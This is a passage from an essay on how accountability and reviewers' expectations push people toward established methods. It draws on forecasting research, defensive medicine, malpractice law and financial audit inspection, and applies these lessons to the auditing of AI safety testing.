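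Process accountability can even help people give up an established method. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared ways to stop decision makers from investing further in failing projects. The three that worked best were judging people on their process, making bad outcomes less threatening, and setting minimum targets in advance that would force a change of policy if the project missed them. A safety team could use all three. It could set a minimum target, for example, by agreeing to replace the old test if it misses more than two of the next ten known faults.

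These results may differ from the tournament's because the tasks were different. In most of the older experiments, the task was stable, the researchers knew the right answers, and people could reach them by carefully following a known procedure. The tournament dealt with world events, which keep changing, so a procedure that worked in September may be less useful by March. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) supports part of this explanation. In three studies, process accountability improved judgement in relatively simple tasks, but not in complex tasks where the meaning of one cue depends on the others. However, complexity is different from change, and the tournament did not include a stable task for comparison.

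The 2014 review by Patil and colleagues offers another explanation, which seems at least as relevant to audits. In most of the older experiments, participants who had to justify their process did not know what the reviewer thought a good process was, so they had to prepare for any objection and considered the evidence more evenly. Employees usually know which procedures their organisation approves of and can follow those. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) had already included this difference in a model of how people respond to accountability, in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. In their model, people who know the reviewer's views and have no past commitments to defend save effort by adopting a position the reviewer will accept.

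In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He argued that, to help, accountability should make people expect to answer to someone they respect but whose views they don't know, and should not press them to justify what they have already said or done. The auditor in the opening example does not fully meet these conditions, because the team can see from the form exactly what she wants. She might get better work by asking the team to defend its choice of test without first revealing which one she prefers.

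Thinking more carefully doesn't always improve judgement. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information. A team that adds every available result to its safety report, in case a reviewer asks, could make a clear warning harder to notice. Reviewers also differ in what they favour. *Do the Right Thing*, which describes an experiment based on an advertising meeting, warns that managers who must justify themselves may favour the style of decision making that their own department respects. A safety researcher who cares most about the opinion of other researchers might therefore choose the new test because it is fashionable.

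The older experiments may also have treated the two groups differently. Patil and colleagues note in their review that people under process accountability typically expected an interview about their methods, which may have made them feel like valued contributors. People under outcome accountability often met no interviewer and received a bonus for good results. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability may therefore have come from feeling respected. This would fit the survey's finding on blame culture, and it suggests that an auditor's tone, as well as the contents of the form, could affect the work.

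These explanations are plausible but not independent, since Tetlock wrote or co-wrote much of the research behind them. None of the experiments involved professional safety engineers whose jobs were at risk.

### Which kind of task is AI safety work?

Some safety work changes little from one release to the next, such as confirming that the team tested the same version of the model that the company released, or that it kept every result. A reviewer who insists on the usual procedure will probably improve this work. The search for ways to misuse a model changes more, because each new model has different abilities and attackers learn from each other. A fixed set of questions that exposed most of the dangerous behaviour in last year's model may miss most of it in this year's. For this work, the tournament is a better guide than the older experiments, and it suggests that a team held accountable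 only for its procedure would gradually fall behind.

However, the forecasters had dozens of clear results to learn from within ten months. A safety team with only a few releases a year, if held accountable for outcomes, would have a reason to look for better methods but little information about which methods were better.

The problem is worst for disasters. Suppose each release has a 1% chance of causing one. A careful forecaster always says 1% and a complacent one always says 0%. In the long run, the careful forecaster will average a Brier score of 0.0198 and the complacent one 0.02, a difference too small for a reviewer to notice. Over 50 releases there is a 60% chance of no disaster, in which case the complacent forecaster will have a perfect record. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, give the example of summer rain in Phoenix, Arizona,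 where someone who always predicts dry weather can be right nearly every day.

In research on terrorism, people assigned blame according to how severe and upsetting an attack was, and largely ignored how likely it had seemed beforehand. Reviewers may make the same mistake when they judge a team after a disaster. An engineer may also look alarmist if her warning leads the company to fix a fault in time, because the disaster she predicted never happens. Tetlock and Mellers list such self-negating predictions among the usual objections to scoring intelligence analysts on accuracy.

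Punishing missed dangers more heavily doesn't necessarily make people better at finding them. Tetlock and Mellers describe three equally skilled analysts who must decide which countries are secretly developing nuclear weapons. One raises the alarm on slight evidence, one needs strong evidence and the third falls in between. Unless accountability improves their skill or their information, it can only make them trade missed dangers for false alarms, or the reverse. That may still be worthwhile. If releasing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the company should hold back any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. But reviewers need to state how they weigh the two errors, or staff will guess from the last mistake they saw punished.

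Outcome accountability is more practical for results that arrive soon. For instance, before outside testers attack a safeguard, the team could state the probability that the testers will break it within a week. Tetlock and Mellers recommend repeated competitions in which different methods predict the same events, which would allow a direct comparison of the old and new safety tests. They also warn that a method that predicts common events well may predict rare ones poorly, so success at predicting weekly attacks would be only indirect evidence of how well a method predicts disasters.

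People can also manipulate the scores they are judged by. Tetlock and Mellers describe managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year. The managers manipulated the timing of shipments and paid in advance for services, which hurt the company. A safety team could improve its record by predicting mostly easy cases, so the reviewer would have to choose the questions.

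A hybrid system could combine short-term predictions with checks on procedure. In the tournament, hybrid accountability produced accuracy close to that of the outcome group and explanations nearly as persuasive as those of the process group. Some banks similarly pay traders more for higher returns but may fire them for exceeding the firm's risk limits, even when they make money. Patil and colleagues caution in their review that people with competing goals often focus on one and neglect the other. A safety team would probably find procedure the easier goal, especially if the auditor's form has ten boxes for procedure and one for the accuracy of the team's predictions.

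## What defensive medicine shows, and where the comparison fails

Participants in accountability experiments have little to lose, but an injured patient may sue a doctor. Chan's *Defensive Medicine Practices in Pennsylvania are Common* defines defensive medicine as care that departs from sound medical practice mainly because of concerns about liability.

Doctors who practise defensive medicine usually either order extra tests, procedures or referrals so that nobody can accuse them of missing something (assurance behaviour), or turn away risky patients and stop offering risky procedures (avoidance behaviour). But a doctor can also protect herself by giving the customary treatment when she believes another would work better. This is the closest medical equivalent of running the old safety test to please an auditor. A study that counts tests or spending could miss it completely, because it might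 involve no extra care and no avoided patients.

### What doctors report

In May 2003, David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania physicians in six specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, including neurosurgery, obstetrics and radiology. They published the results in 2005. According to Fox News' *Doctors' malpractice fears hurt health care*, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, and 92% said they ordered extra tests, procedures or referrals.

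Several major insurers had left Pennsylvania since 2000, and liability insurance premiums had risen sharply. The physicians may have described their own behaviour accurately, but they worked in risky specialties during a crisis, and they had a motive to blame the legal system for bad medicine because they were paying the premiums.

*Practice of defensive medicine among surgeons in Ethiopia* cites other surveys that found rates of defensive medicine from 6.7% to 99.8% in different countries. Laws differ between countries, but a range that wide probably also means that researchers asked different questions. The same paper describes a European review that counted fear of overlooking a severe illness as a defensive motive, though many patients would consider that part of being a good doctor.

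### What happens when doctors face less liability

Economists have tried to avoid these problems by measuring how treatment changes when liability does. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, used data on all elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990 under Medicare, the US public insurance programme. Some states changed their malpractice laws during this period. Reforms that directly reduced liability pressure on doctors and hospitals lowered medical spending by 5 to 9%, without substantially affecting deaths or complications.

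These reforms reduced liability but did not remove it. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studies the US Military Health System, where active-duty patients cannot sue over negligent care at a military hospital. They can sue over care at a civilian hospital, and their dependants can sue in either place.

Military and civilian hospitals differ in many other ways, so directly comparing their spending would not isolate the effect of immunity. Dependants can serve as a control group because they can sue in both places. Suppose a hospital stay on base costs 12% less than one off base for active-duty patients, but only 7% less for dependants. Immunity cannot explain the 7% difference. The remaining 5 percentage points are an estimate of its effect, provided that the other differences between the hospitals affect both groups equally.

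Patients who go off base may also be sicker than those who stay. Frakes and Gruber therefore used closures of base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to civilian hospitals regardless of their health. They found "suggestive evidence" that immunity reduces inpatient spending by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), in which the economics research organisation NBER summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that patients who could not sue received 22% less diagnostic testing.

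Both studies suggest that doctors provide some care that protects them without noticeably helping patients. However, a study can miss a small harm, especially among active-duty patients, who tend to be healthier than the general population. NBER calls the evidence on health outcomes inconclusive. It also notes that military doctors are more likely to be salaried, so they may respond to liability differently from doctors who earn more by doing more tests.

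### Why the surveys suggest a larger effect

The main reason is that the survey counted doctors and the economists measured spending. *Physician spending and subsequent risk of malpractice claims* describes the Pennsylvania result, 93%, as the share of physicians who "sometimes or often" practised defensive medicine. A doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a month might count the same as one who orders five a day. If almost every doctor did slightly too much, spending might still be only 5% higher than without lawsuits.

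Doctors may also order a test for several reasons at once. A doctor who wants to rule out a tumour and avoid a lawsuit can truthfully call the scan defensive, even though she would have ordered it without the legal risk.

The economic estimates could also be too low. Military doctors treat some patients who can sue and others who can't, and they are unlikely to practice completely differently with each group. Habits from training may outlast the legal risk that produced them. Avoidance is particularly hard to see in hospital spending, because when one surgeon turns a patient away, another may perform the same operation at the same cost.

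A survey of AI safety engineers would have the same limitation. If 90% said they sometimes chose tests defensively, this would show the motive was common, but not how many tests they would choose differently without it.

### When courts changed the standard

The research on spending doesn't test whether doctors conform to custom. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) tests this more directly by studying a change in whose customs set the legal standard of care.

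American courts traditionally applied a "locality rule", which judged doctors by the customary practices of other doctors in the area. In 1967, Washington's Supreme Court worried that a small group of careless doctors could set a local standard lower than the law required. Many states later adopted national standards, partly because medical schools had standardised their teaching and doctors had national board certification.

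These changes make it possible to test whether doctors follow the practices that courts will compare them with. If they do, treatment rates in a state should move toward the national average after it adopts a national standard. Suppose doctors deliver 25% of babies by caesarean nationally and 20% in one state. If the gap narrows by 40%, the state's rate will rise to 22%. In a state that starts at 30%, the same narrowing will lower the rate to 28%. Conformity can therefore increase treatment in some states and reduce it in others, and an average across all the states could hide both changes.

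Frakes used a national survey of hospital discharges from 1977 to 2005, with about 260,000 records a year. His law data covered 16 states and the District of Columbia that changed their standard during the period. All of them adopted a national standard except Maryland, which abandoned one. He focused on childbirth and intensive heart treatment because both nearly always took place in hospital, so a shift to outpatient care was less likely to distort the results.

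After states adopted national standards, the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and diagnostic procedures narrowed by 30 to 50%. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* (Frakes and colleagues, 2015) later found that county surgery rates also moved toward national rates, especially in rural counties.

States might have been growing more alike for other reasons, so Frakes ran several checks. In one, he took states whose laws had not changed and generated 5,000 sets of imaginary law changes. His actual estimate for caesareans fell at the 0.7th percentile of the resulting estimates, so chance is an unlikely explanation. His finding also held when he left out each of the 17 jurisdictions in turn.

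Another check used hospital admissions for heart attacks, strokes, gastrointestinal bleeding and hip fractures. Doctors have little choice about admitting these patients, so a change in the legal standard shouldn't affect how many are admitted. If admissions had also become more alike, something other than the law would probably have explained the change in caesareans. The average gap in admissions fell by only about 3%, and none of the four results was statistically distinguishable from zero.

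This is good evidence that doctors respond to the standard by which courts judge them. It is weaker evidence of defensive decisions, because Frakes didn't observe which treatments doctors privately preferred. A rural obstetrician might have read about national practice after the law changed and decided it was better. *The Effect of Malpractice Law on Physician Supply* raises the possibility that doctors prefer to work where the law favours the kind of medicine they know. If so, some of the change could have come from new doctors moving in rather than from existing doctors changing how they practised.

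The study is also limited because it compares one custom with another. The treatments that spread were already normal elsewhere in the country, and expert witnesses could defend them. The study therefore provides little evidence about doctors who try something that hardly anyone uses. For AI, the closest parallel would be a test that several developers already run and that auditors then begin to expect from the others.

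Frakes and Jena argue that the content of the clinical standard may matter more than the size of the penalty. In their view, malpractice liability has had a limited independent role partly because it mostly holds doctors to industry custom. They find evidence that practice may respond more when the standard changes. Studies of limits on damages could therefore underestimate the effect of changing the standard.

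The cost model gives a similar result. With no objections beforehand, the expected private cost in the first example is 0.4 for the established method and 0.6 for the novel one. Halving both penalties reduces these to 0.2 and 0.3, so the chooser still picks the established method. If reviewers instead expect the novel method and the two penalties are swapped, the costs become 1.2 for the established method and 0.2 for the novel one. An auditor who wants better tests may therefore achieve more by changing which method reviewers expect than by changing the size of the penalties.

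### How jurors judge doctors who use AI

Medical AI can be used to study less familiar treatments, since it may recommend care that departs from custom. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes a legal analysis arguing that doctors are safest using AI to confirm decisions they would have made anyway, because following the standard of care protects them. If doctors used AI this way, a system that worked better than they do would do little good, because they would ignore it whenever it disagreed with them.

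*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested whether potential jurors would judge physicians this way. Each of 2,000 US adults received one of four scenarios, in which an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard care and the physician either accepted or rejected the recommendation. The physician's decision harmed the patient in every scenario, and participants judged whether the physician was liable.

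Physicians reduced their risk of liability by accepting an AI system's recommendation of standard care. But when the system recommended nonstandard care, physicians who rejected it and gave standard care got no similar protection, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Tobia and colleagues described potential jurors as "surprisingly favorable" to the use of AI in precision medicine.

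This is evidence against a simple version of the unequal penalty, in which reviewers always punish the unconventional choice more. Similarly, a written recommendation from an independent evaluator might give a safety team some protection for using its new test, and might make the old test harder to defend if the team ignored the recommendation.

But the protection could lead to a different kind of defensive decision. A doctor who thinks the AI system is wrong might accept its advice because jurors are likely to blame her for overruling it. If developers start using AI systems to choose safety tests, their engineers could have the same incentive to defer to them.

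Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes an experiment with mock jurors on a malpractice case about a radiologist and a patient with irreversible brain damage. The place of AI in the radiologist's workflow affected how the jurors judged liability. Reviewers may therefore care about the order of work as well as the method. Doctors could respond by adopting a workflow that looks more careful, whether or not it catches more errors.

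Participants in an online experiment read a short story and give an opinion, whereas real jurors hear from opposing experts, receive instructions from a judge and have to agree with each other. Doctors may also fear juries more than they need to, in which case favourable attitudes among jurors would do little to change medical practice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) notes that in some countries liability depends on court-appointed experts instead of lay jurors. An AI auditor is closer to one of these experts. She may know the established test well and have strong opinions about good practice, so a jury's tolerance is a poor guide to hers.

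### Liability can also encourage invention

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) found that limits on liability led to fewer inventions on average, the opposite of what we would expect if fear of lawsuits mainly kept doctors away from new technology. Galasso and Luo combined US patent data with state legal reforms from 1985 to 2005, concentrating on caps on damages for losses such as pain and suffering. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they put the fall in patents for medical instruments at about 14%. The effect was strongest in the medical fields where doctors were most likely to face a claim.

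They argue that liability can lead doctors either to avoid a device because it might expose them to lawsuits, or to buy it because it makes injuries, and therefore lawsuits, less likely. A cap on damages weakens both motives. The fall in patents suggests that the second motive was stronger on average, so the caps reduced demand for new devices. This fits the cost model, where a larger penalty gives the chooser more reason to reduce the chance of failure.

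The result fits poorly with Parchomovsky and Stein's argument that courts penalize innovators, but doesn't refute it. They expected inventors to keep refining conventional technology, and Galasso and Luo's data would include patents for such refinements. Galasso and Luo also found no apparent effect on the number of highest- and lowest-quality inventions. So the patents that disappeared were mostly of middling quality, and liability may do little to encourage breakthroughs. Patent counts also don't show how many injuries the missing devices would have prevented.

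*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo) examined lawsuits against medical device makers, which resemble AI developers more than doctors do. Defendants and other firms selling the same kind of device became less likely to introduce new products, but their patenting did not slow. Litigation also appeared to lead firms to develop safer devices. Fewer new products can be a loss to patients, but a frontier AI developer that delayed a release while it improved its safeguards might be doing what reviewers wanted.

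These studies support the idea that developers have an incentive to find better safety methods when failure is expensive for them. They give less support to the idea that audits create this incentive, unless the auditor can tell whether a method has reduced the chance of failure.

### Lawsuits over patients and reviews of developers

A malpractice lawsuit normally follows an injury, whereas an auditor visits whether or not anything has gone wrong. Most of the medical evidence therefore concerns the second part of the cost model, pL, the chance of failure multiplied by the penalty. The cost of reviewers' objections, a, may matter more for an AI safety team. The 5% from Frakes and Gruber is not an estimate of how often audits will change the choice of safety test.

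The finding that patients were no worse off is also hard to apply to AI. A cautious doctor can order a scan and still give the treatment she prefers, and someone else usually pays for the scan. The safety team in the opening example can run only one test, so the defensive choice replaces the better test and could do harm even if extra testing in hospitals mostly just wastes money. The hospital evidence would be more relevant to a team with a month to spare, which could run both tests.

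Avoiding difficult cases might be more harmful in AI than in medicine. If a surgeon turns away a complicated patient, another surgeon may still operate. But if a developer avoids assessing a dangerous ability because the results would be hard to defend, outsiders may not have enough access to the model to assess it themselves. An auditor can reduce this risk by asking which abilities the developer considered and decided not to test.

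Audits have one advantage over lawsuits: an auditor can examine every use of a safety test since the last visit, including those that found nothing. This should make her less likely to overreact to one failure. A court typically considers a single harmed patient, and jurors may overlook the many patients the same method helped.

Conformity is the part of the medical comparison most likely to apply to audits. Frakes found that doctors changed their practice when courts changed the standard, even though any one doctor was unlikely to be sued over a particular decision. Developers who are audited regularly have a more predictable reason to meet the reviewer's standard. If that standard includes a better test, the same pressure could lead developers to use a test they would otherwise have ignored.

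But doctors could conform to a national custom formed by many thousands of people treating millions of patients. Far fewer companies develop frontier AI. A habit shared by three or four of them could become the industry's custom before anyone checked whether it worked, much as a few careless doctors could once set the standard for a town.

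## What happens when financial auditors are inspected

Financial auditing is closer to AI auditing than medicine is, because inspection is a routine part of the work. An audit firm checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are fair. An outside reviewer may later judge the work from the firm's file on that audit. For companies listed in the United States, the reviewer is an inspector from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB inspects the firms with the most listed clients every year. For audits of private companies, the reviewer is often a peer (an accountant from another firm).

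The financial auditor is therefore in the same position as the AI safety team in the opening example, with the inspector in the role of the AI auditor.

### How judgement becomes a list

An inspector depends on the audit file because she was not in the room when the auditor questioned the finance director. PCAOB rules require the file to contain enough for an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit to understand what the team did, what it found and what it concluded. Firms meet this requirement with standard forms, checklists and signatures. They turn the question of whether a company's sales are real into a list of steps: the team drew a sample of invoices, matched each one to a delivery record and noted any mismatches, and a manager signed the page.

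Sampling suits this system well. If 5% of invoices were wrong, a random sample of 59 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). A team that checks 59 invoices and finds no errors can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% are wrong. The inspector can count the invoices and repeat the calculation. But such a small sample will almost certainly miss rare fraud. If ten of a company's 200,000 invoices are fake, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 0.3%.

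Audit data analytics uses software to look for patterns and anomalies in a company's records. One form checks every transaction against rules, such as requiring a shipping record for each sale. It would examine all ten fake invoices but flag only those that broke a rule. It might also flag 3,000 genuine invoices with typing errors, and the team would have to decide how many to investigate. An inspector has no familiar formula for judging that decision. *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion and Use of Audit Data Analytics* (2020), a working paper, notes that US standards at the time dealt only with traditional sampling as a way to collect evidence.

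Standard forms can also make auditors less observant. Some firms give staff forms that already contain last year's risk assessments. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy* reports an experiment with audit staff, which replicated earlier evidence that these forms make risk assessments less accurate. An inspector may still see nothing wrong with the form, because every box has an answer.

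### Reviewers who judge quality by effort

Audit firms have spent billions of dollars on analytics while worrying about how reviewers will judge its use. In *Auditing with data and analytics*, Emett, Kaplan and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments to test whether this worry was justified. The participants were audit partners and managers who knew about analytics and had reviewed other auditors' work. Each one reviewed a hypothetical audit.

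In the first experiment, reviewers with an average of 17 years' experience assessed an audit. Half saw one that used analytics and half saw one that used traditional procedures. The researchers made the statistical results identical, so both audits gave the same level of assurance. Reviewers rated the analytics audit lower on measures of quality, which covered how good the procedure was, whether it could detect errors in the accounts, and how it affected the risk of legal liability. They also thought it had taken less effort, and further analysis suggested that this was why they rated it lower.

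Emett and colleagues call this the effort heuristic, the tendency to judge the quality of work by how much effort seems to have gone into it. Reviewers may learn it from experience. Suppose that teams working by hand find 90% of errors in 40 hours and 50% in ten hours. Hours are then a good clue to quality. But if software lets a team find 90% of errors in ten hours, a reviewer who goes by hours will assume it found 50%. In *Perceptions about analytics-aided audit quality* (2020), a Journal of Accountancy interview with the researchers, Kaplan accepts that effort generally does lead to good outcomes, which makes the habit hard to correct.

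Mauldin, another of the researchers, was struck that the reviewers ignored the money and work firms had put into building the tools. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by overlooking the six months engineers spent building a test that takes one afternoon to run.

The second experiment tested whether a speech could change reviewers' minds. This group had an average of 24 years' experience. Before seeing the audit, each reviewer read one of two randomly assigned speeches. One emphasised effort. In the other, a respected member of the profession emphasised execution, arguing that some procedures take a lot of work without improving an audit much, and that performing the right procedures matters more. Neither speech mentioned analytics.

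Reviewers who read the effort speech rated analytics lower, as in the first experiment, while those who read the execution speech rated the two approaches about the same. The execution speech made reviewers far less likely to treat effort as a sign of quality, though it wasn't meant to change how much effort they thought analytics took.

This remedy is easy to apply, but the reviewers read the speech immediately before judging a single imaginary audit. The effect might fade over a year of ordinary inspections, or when a reviewer returns to a checklist that emphasises manual work. Because both audits gave equal assurance, the experiments show that reviewers can underrate a new method that is as good as the old one. They didn't test whether reviewers would reject one that is clearly better. In the interview, Emett similarly advises firms to use analytics to improve their audits, because reviewers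 may object if firms only use it to do the same job for less.

A 2018 draft of *Stakeholder perceptions of data and analytics based auditing techniques*, later published by Ballou, Grenier and Reffett (2021), did not find the same penalty. Peer reviewers saw no difference in quality between sampling, analytics that tested every transaction and analytics that used predictive models. The effort heuristic is therefore a plausible danger, but it may not affect every reviewer.

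Each reviewer in Emett's experiments also saw only one kind of audit, and people may judge more sensibly when they can compare. *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion and Use of Audit Data Analytics* describes a 2010 experiment in which jurors blamed auditors more for identifying a risk of fraud than for never noticing it. When each juror saw the work of both an auditor who investigated possible fraud and one who did not, they were less likely to blame the one who investigated. An AI safety team could similarly run both tests on a few small models and show the auditor the results side by side.

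### Jurors who prefer analytics

Barr-Pulliam, Brown and Sanderson (2022) found in *The effects of the internal control opinion and use of audit data analytics* that potential jurors viewed analytics more favourably than Emett's reviewers did. In the working paper, they describe recruiting 800 US adults online to read the transcript of a fictional trial. A pension fund was suing a shipping company's auditors for negligence after losing money on the company, whose sales figures turned out to be wrong.

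The researchers varied whether the auditors had checked a sample of the company's shipping transactions or used analytics to check them all. They also varied whether the auditors had approved the company's internal controls, meaning its safeguards against errors in the accounts, or issued an adverse opinion warning that the controls were weak. Participants gave a verdict and said how sure they were, and the researchers combined the two answers into a negligence score from 0 to 100. Participants also rated audit quality out of ten.

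| Auditors' opinion on internal controls | Quality rating, sampling | Quality rating, analytics | Difference in negligence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 7.38 | 7.93 | 6.3 points worse for sampling |
| Adverse | 7.58 | 7.73 | 4.9 points worse for analytics |

Overall, 35% of the jurors in the study found the auditors guilty. When the auditors had approved the controls, jurors rated work done with analytics as better and blamed the auditors who used it less. When the auditors had warned about the controls, the difference in quality ratings was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also treat the difference in negligence scores as indistinguishable from chance, although it was nearly as large as in the first case and jurors now blamed the auditors who used analytics more.

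The difference in quality ratings after a clean opinion is fairly convincing, but the evidence that analytics protects auditors from blame is weaker. That evidence comes from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the p-value was 0.030. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. Across both kinds of opinion, the choice of method had no clear effect on negligence scores. About one in six participants also misremembered which method the auditors had used.

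Any of three differences could explain why jurors favoured analytics when experienced reviewers marked it down. Jurors have rarely done an audit by hand, so they may not be used to judging one by the hours it took. They also chose between checking everything and checking a part, whereas Emett's reviewers saw methods that gave equal assurance. Finally, jurors knew that the audit had failed.

In the draft by Ballou and colleagues, jurors viewed testing every transaction as favourably as sampling, but predictive models less favourably than testing every transaction. This suggests that jurors don't simply favour new technology. Perhaps "we checked them all" is easier to defend than "our model estimated what the total should be". An AI safety team might similarly find it easier to tell a jury that it tried 50,000 attacks than to explain how a statistical model predicts the ones the team didn't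 try.

Jurors can also punish a practice that regulators allow. Outside auditors may rely on some of the work of a company's internal auditors, which can save time. According to *Does Susceptibility to the Numerosity Heuristic Impact Juror Assessments of Auditors' Liability?*, jurors judged outside auditors more negligent for relying on internal auditors' work in audits of companies with several locations, but not in audits of a single location. A firm that avoids this practice may therefore be worried about jurors, even if its inspector has no objection.

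### Why firms were slow to rely on analytics

For *An Exploratory Study into the Use of Audit Data Analytics*, Eilifsen, Kinserdal and colleagues (2020) interviewed the heads of professional practice at five international audit firms in Norway, then surveyed 216 partners, managers and other staff about 109 audits. Auditors made limited use of analytics, even in the audits where the firms had expected a lot of it, and rarely used advanced techniques. None of the firms required advanced tools.

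All five heads were very unsure how inspectors would treat evidence from analytics. Norway's regulator had told several firms that it would look at finished audits and then form an opinion. A firm therefore couldn't find out whether its method was acceptable until after relying on it.

All five firms told their teams not to use analytics as the only evidence in audits that the PCAOB, the American inspector, could inspect. The heads attributed this directly to the risk of inspection. For other audits, the firms had not given general approval to use analytics alone either, but they left the decision to the partner and the team. This difference within the same firms is good evidence that inspection affected their methods.

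However, the rule still allowed auditors to use analytics alongside traditional procedures, and they mostly used it that way. If analytics alone would have been enough, the extra procedures wasted time, as an unnecessary scan does in a hospital.

Factors other than inspection also limited the use of analytics. The head of one firm felt little pressure from clients, thought it too costly to try new tools on real audits, and preferred to wait until offices in other countries had tested them. Staff rated their skill in programming and handling data at 3.4 out of 7, below the midpoint. Auditors used analytics more when the client had an integrated computer system, presumably because the data was easier to obtain.

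Some clients, however, encouraged firms to use new technology. Companies looking for a new auditor had begun to ask about it, and firms promoted analytics in their bids and used them more on newly won audits. An AI developer whose customers ask how it finds dangerous faults might also have a commercial reason to adopt a new test that its auditor doesn't yet recognise.

Studies from other countries also found slow adoption. Eilifsen and colleagues cite a UK regulator's review of 19 audits from 2015, which found that auditors used basic tools and little or no advanced analytics. They also cite a Canadian survey of 394 auditors, in which 20% had used advanced analytics. In interviews for *The Data Analytics Journey* (Austin, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021), company managers and auditors were confused and frustrated by the lack of rules specific to analytics. These findings are consistent with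 fear of inspectors, but also with more ordinary reasons for slow adoption.

An experiment can better isolate the effect of inspection. Cao, Duh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Auditors' Reliance on Data Analytics under Inspection Risk*, gave auditors from the Big Four firms either a high or a low risk of inspection. They also prompted the auditors to think of ability either as fixed or as something people can develop. Nankai University's *NKU Scholars Involved in Publishing a Top Accounting Journal* (2022) reports that a high risk of inspection reduced reliance on analytics among those prompted to think of ability as fixed. Someone who thinks criticism reveals a permanent lack of talent has more reason to avoid it, so how a firm treats mistakes may affect which methods its staff will risk using.

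### A protection that backfired

The clearest evidence of defensive decisions among auditors comes from *Does an Audit Judgment Rule Increase or Decrease Auditors' Use of Innovative Audit Procedures?* (Kang, Piercey and Trotman, 2020). The proposed audit judgment rule would stop courts and inspectors from second-guessing judgements that auditors had made rigorously and in good faith. American company directors already have similar protection for business decisions. Supporters hoped the rule would free auditors to use better methods, and Kang, Trotman and Trotman (2015), in *The effect of an Audit Judgment Rule*, had thought it would probably encourage innovative procedures.

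When Kang and colleagues tested the rule on audit managers and senior staff, it instead made them less likely to choose innovative procedures, particularly when the audit was risky, even though they believed these procedures were more effective than traditional ones. In a further experiment with experienced auditors, the effect persisted even when the firm's national office approved the procedures as reasonable.

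The likely reason is that auditors had to be able to prove they had been rigorous, which is easier with a familiar procedure. In the cost model's original example, the private cost is 0.4 for the established method and 0.7 for the novel one, a difference of 0.3. Suppose the rule cuts the penalty for failure to 5 for both methods. The established method then costs 0.2, and the novel one costs 0.1 plus the cost of defending it. The novel method would be at a greater disadvantage than before only if the cost of defending it rose from 0.1 to more than 0.4.

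That is a large increase, so auditors may not have been weighing costs so precisely. Kang and colleagues base their prediction on goal activation theory, which implies here that reminding people to justify a decision can make them care more about having a justification. The protection may have made auditors think more about defending themselves in court, although it was meant to relieve that concern.

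This is close to proof that auditors make defensive decisions, although an auditor could also reject a procedure they think is more effective because it is too expensive. The decisions were also hypothetical. Still, lawmakers who want to protect AI developers that try new safety tests should be careful about making that protection depend on the developer proving, after a disaster, that it was rigorous.

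### Good reasons to distrust a new procedure

Reviewers are sometimes right to be suspicious when an auditor relies on comparing sales with a forecast. Suppose each shop in a chain of 100 has sales of about £1 million, and one shop invents an extra £500,000. That raises the shop's sales by half but the chain's by only 0.5%. An auditor who compares the chain's total with a forecast will probably see a close match, and may wrongly take it as evidence that the accounts are correct.

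*Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?* examines this kind of mistake. In one experiment, some auditors had to evaluate the weaknesses of a totals-based procedure before they calculated its result. They gave the procedure less weight than auditors who had no such prompt. The prompt had no effect on graduate students, apparently because it works only for people who already know what makes a procedure precise. Before running a new test, a safety team could similarly list the faults it would miss, and a reviewer could ask to see the list.

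Auditors may also ignore a problem that a tool finds. Li, Gold and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment in which an analytic test gave auditors a warning sign of fraud. Auditors now often use tests that others built, and may feel less ownership of them (Shipman, 2025). AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors were less likely to follow up on warning signs if they had not helped develop the test, but that an inexpensive intervention significantly improved their performance.

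This is awkward for firms that try to make analytics more defensible by standardising it. At one of the Norwegian firms, a separate team of specialists prepared standard analyses for the auditors. Inspectors may find such analyses easier to check because they look the same in every file. But if auditors are less inclined to follow up on the results, the audits could get worse. AI developers could have a similar problem if they all buy the same approved test from a supplier and nobody on their safety teams feels responsible for its warnings.

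### What inspection improves

Inspectors may improve audits even if they discourage some new methods. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox tested whether they do in a 2017 paper, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* They compared how often inspectors found faults in internal control audits across audit firms and over time. When inspectors reported more faults, firms responded by issuing more adverse opinions on their clients' controls.

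DeFond and Lennox found that firms issued more adverse opinions on internal controls to clients whose accounts contained errors, and who therefore deserved them. A rise in adverse opinions alone could be defensive, because an auditor who warns about everyone's controls can never be accused of missing a weakness. Audit fees also rose, which suggests that the firms did more work and didn't just change their conclusions.

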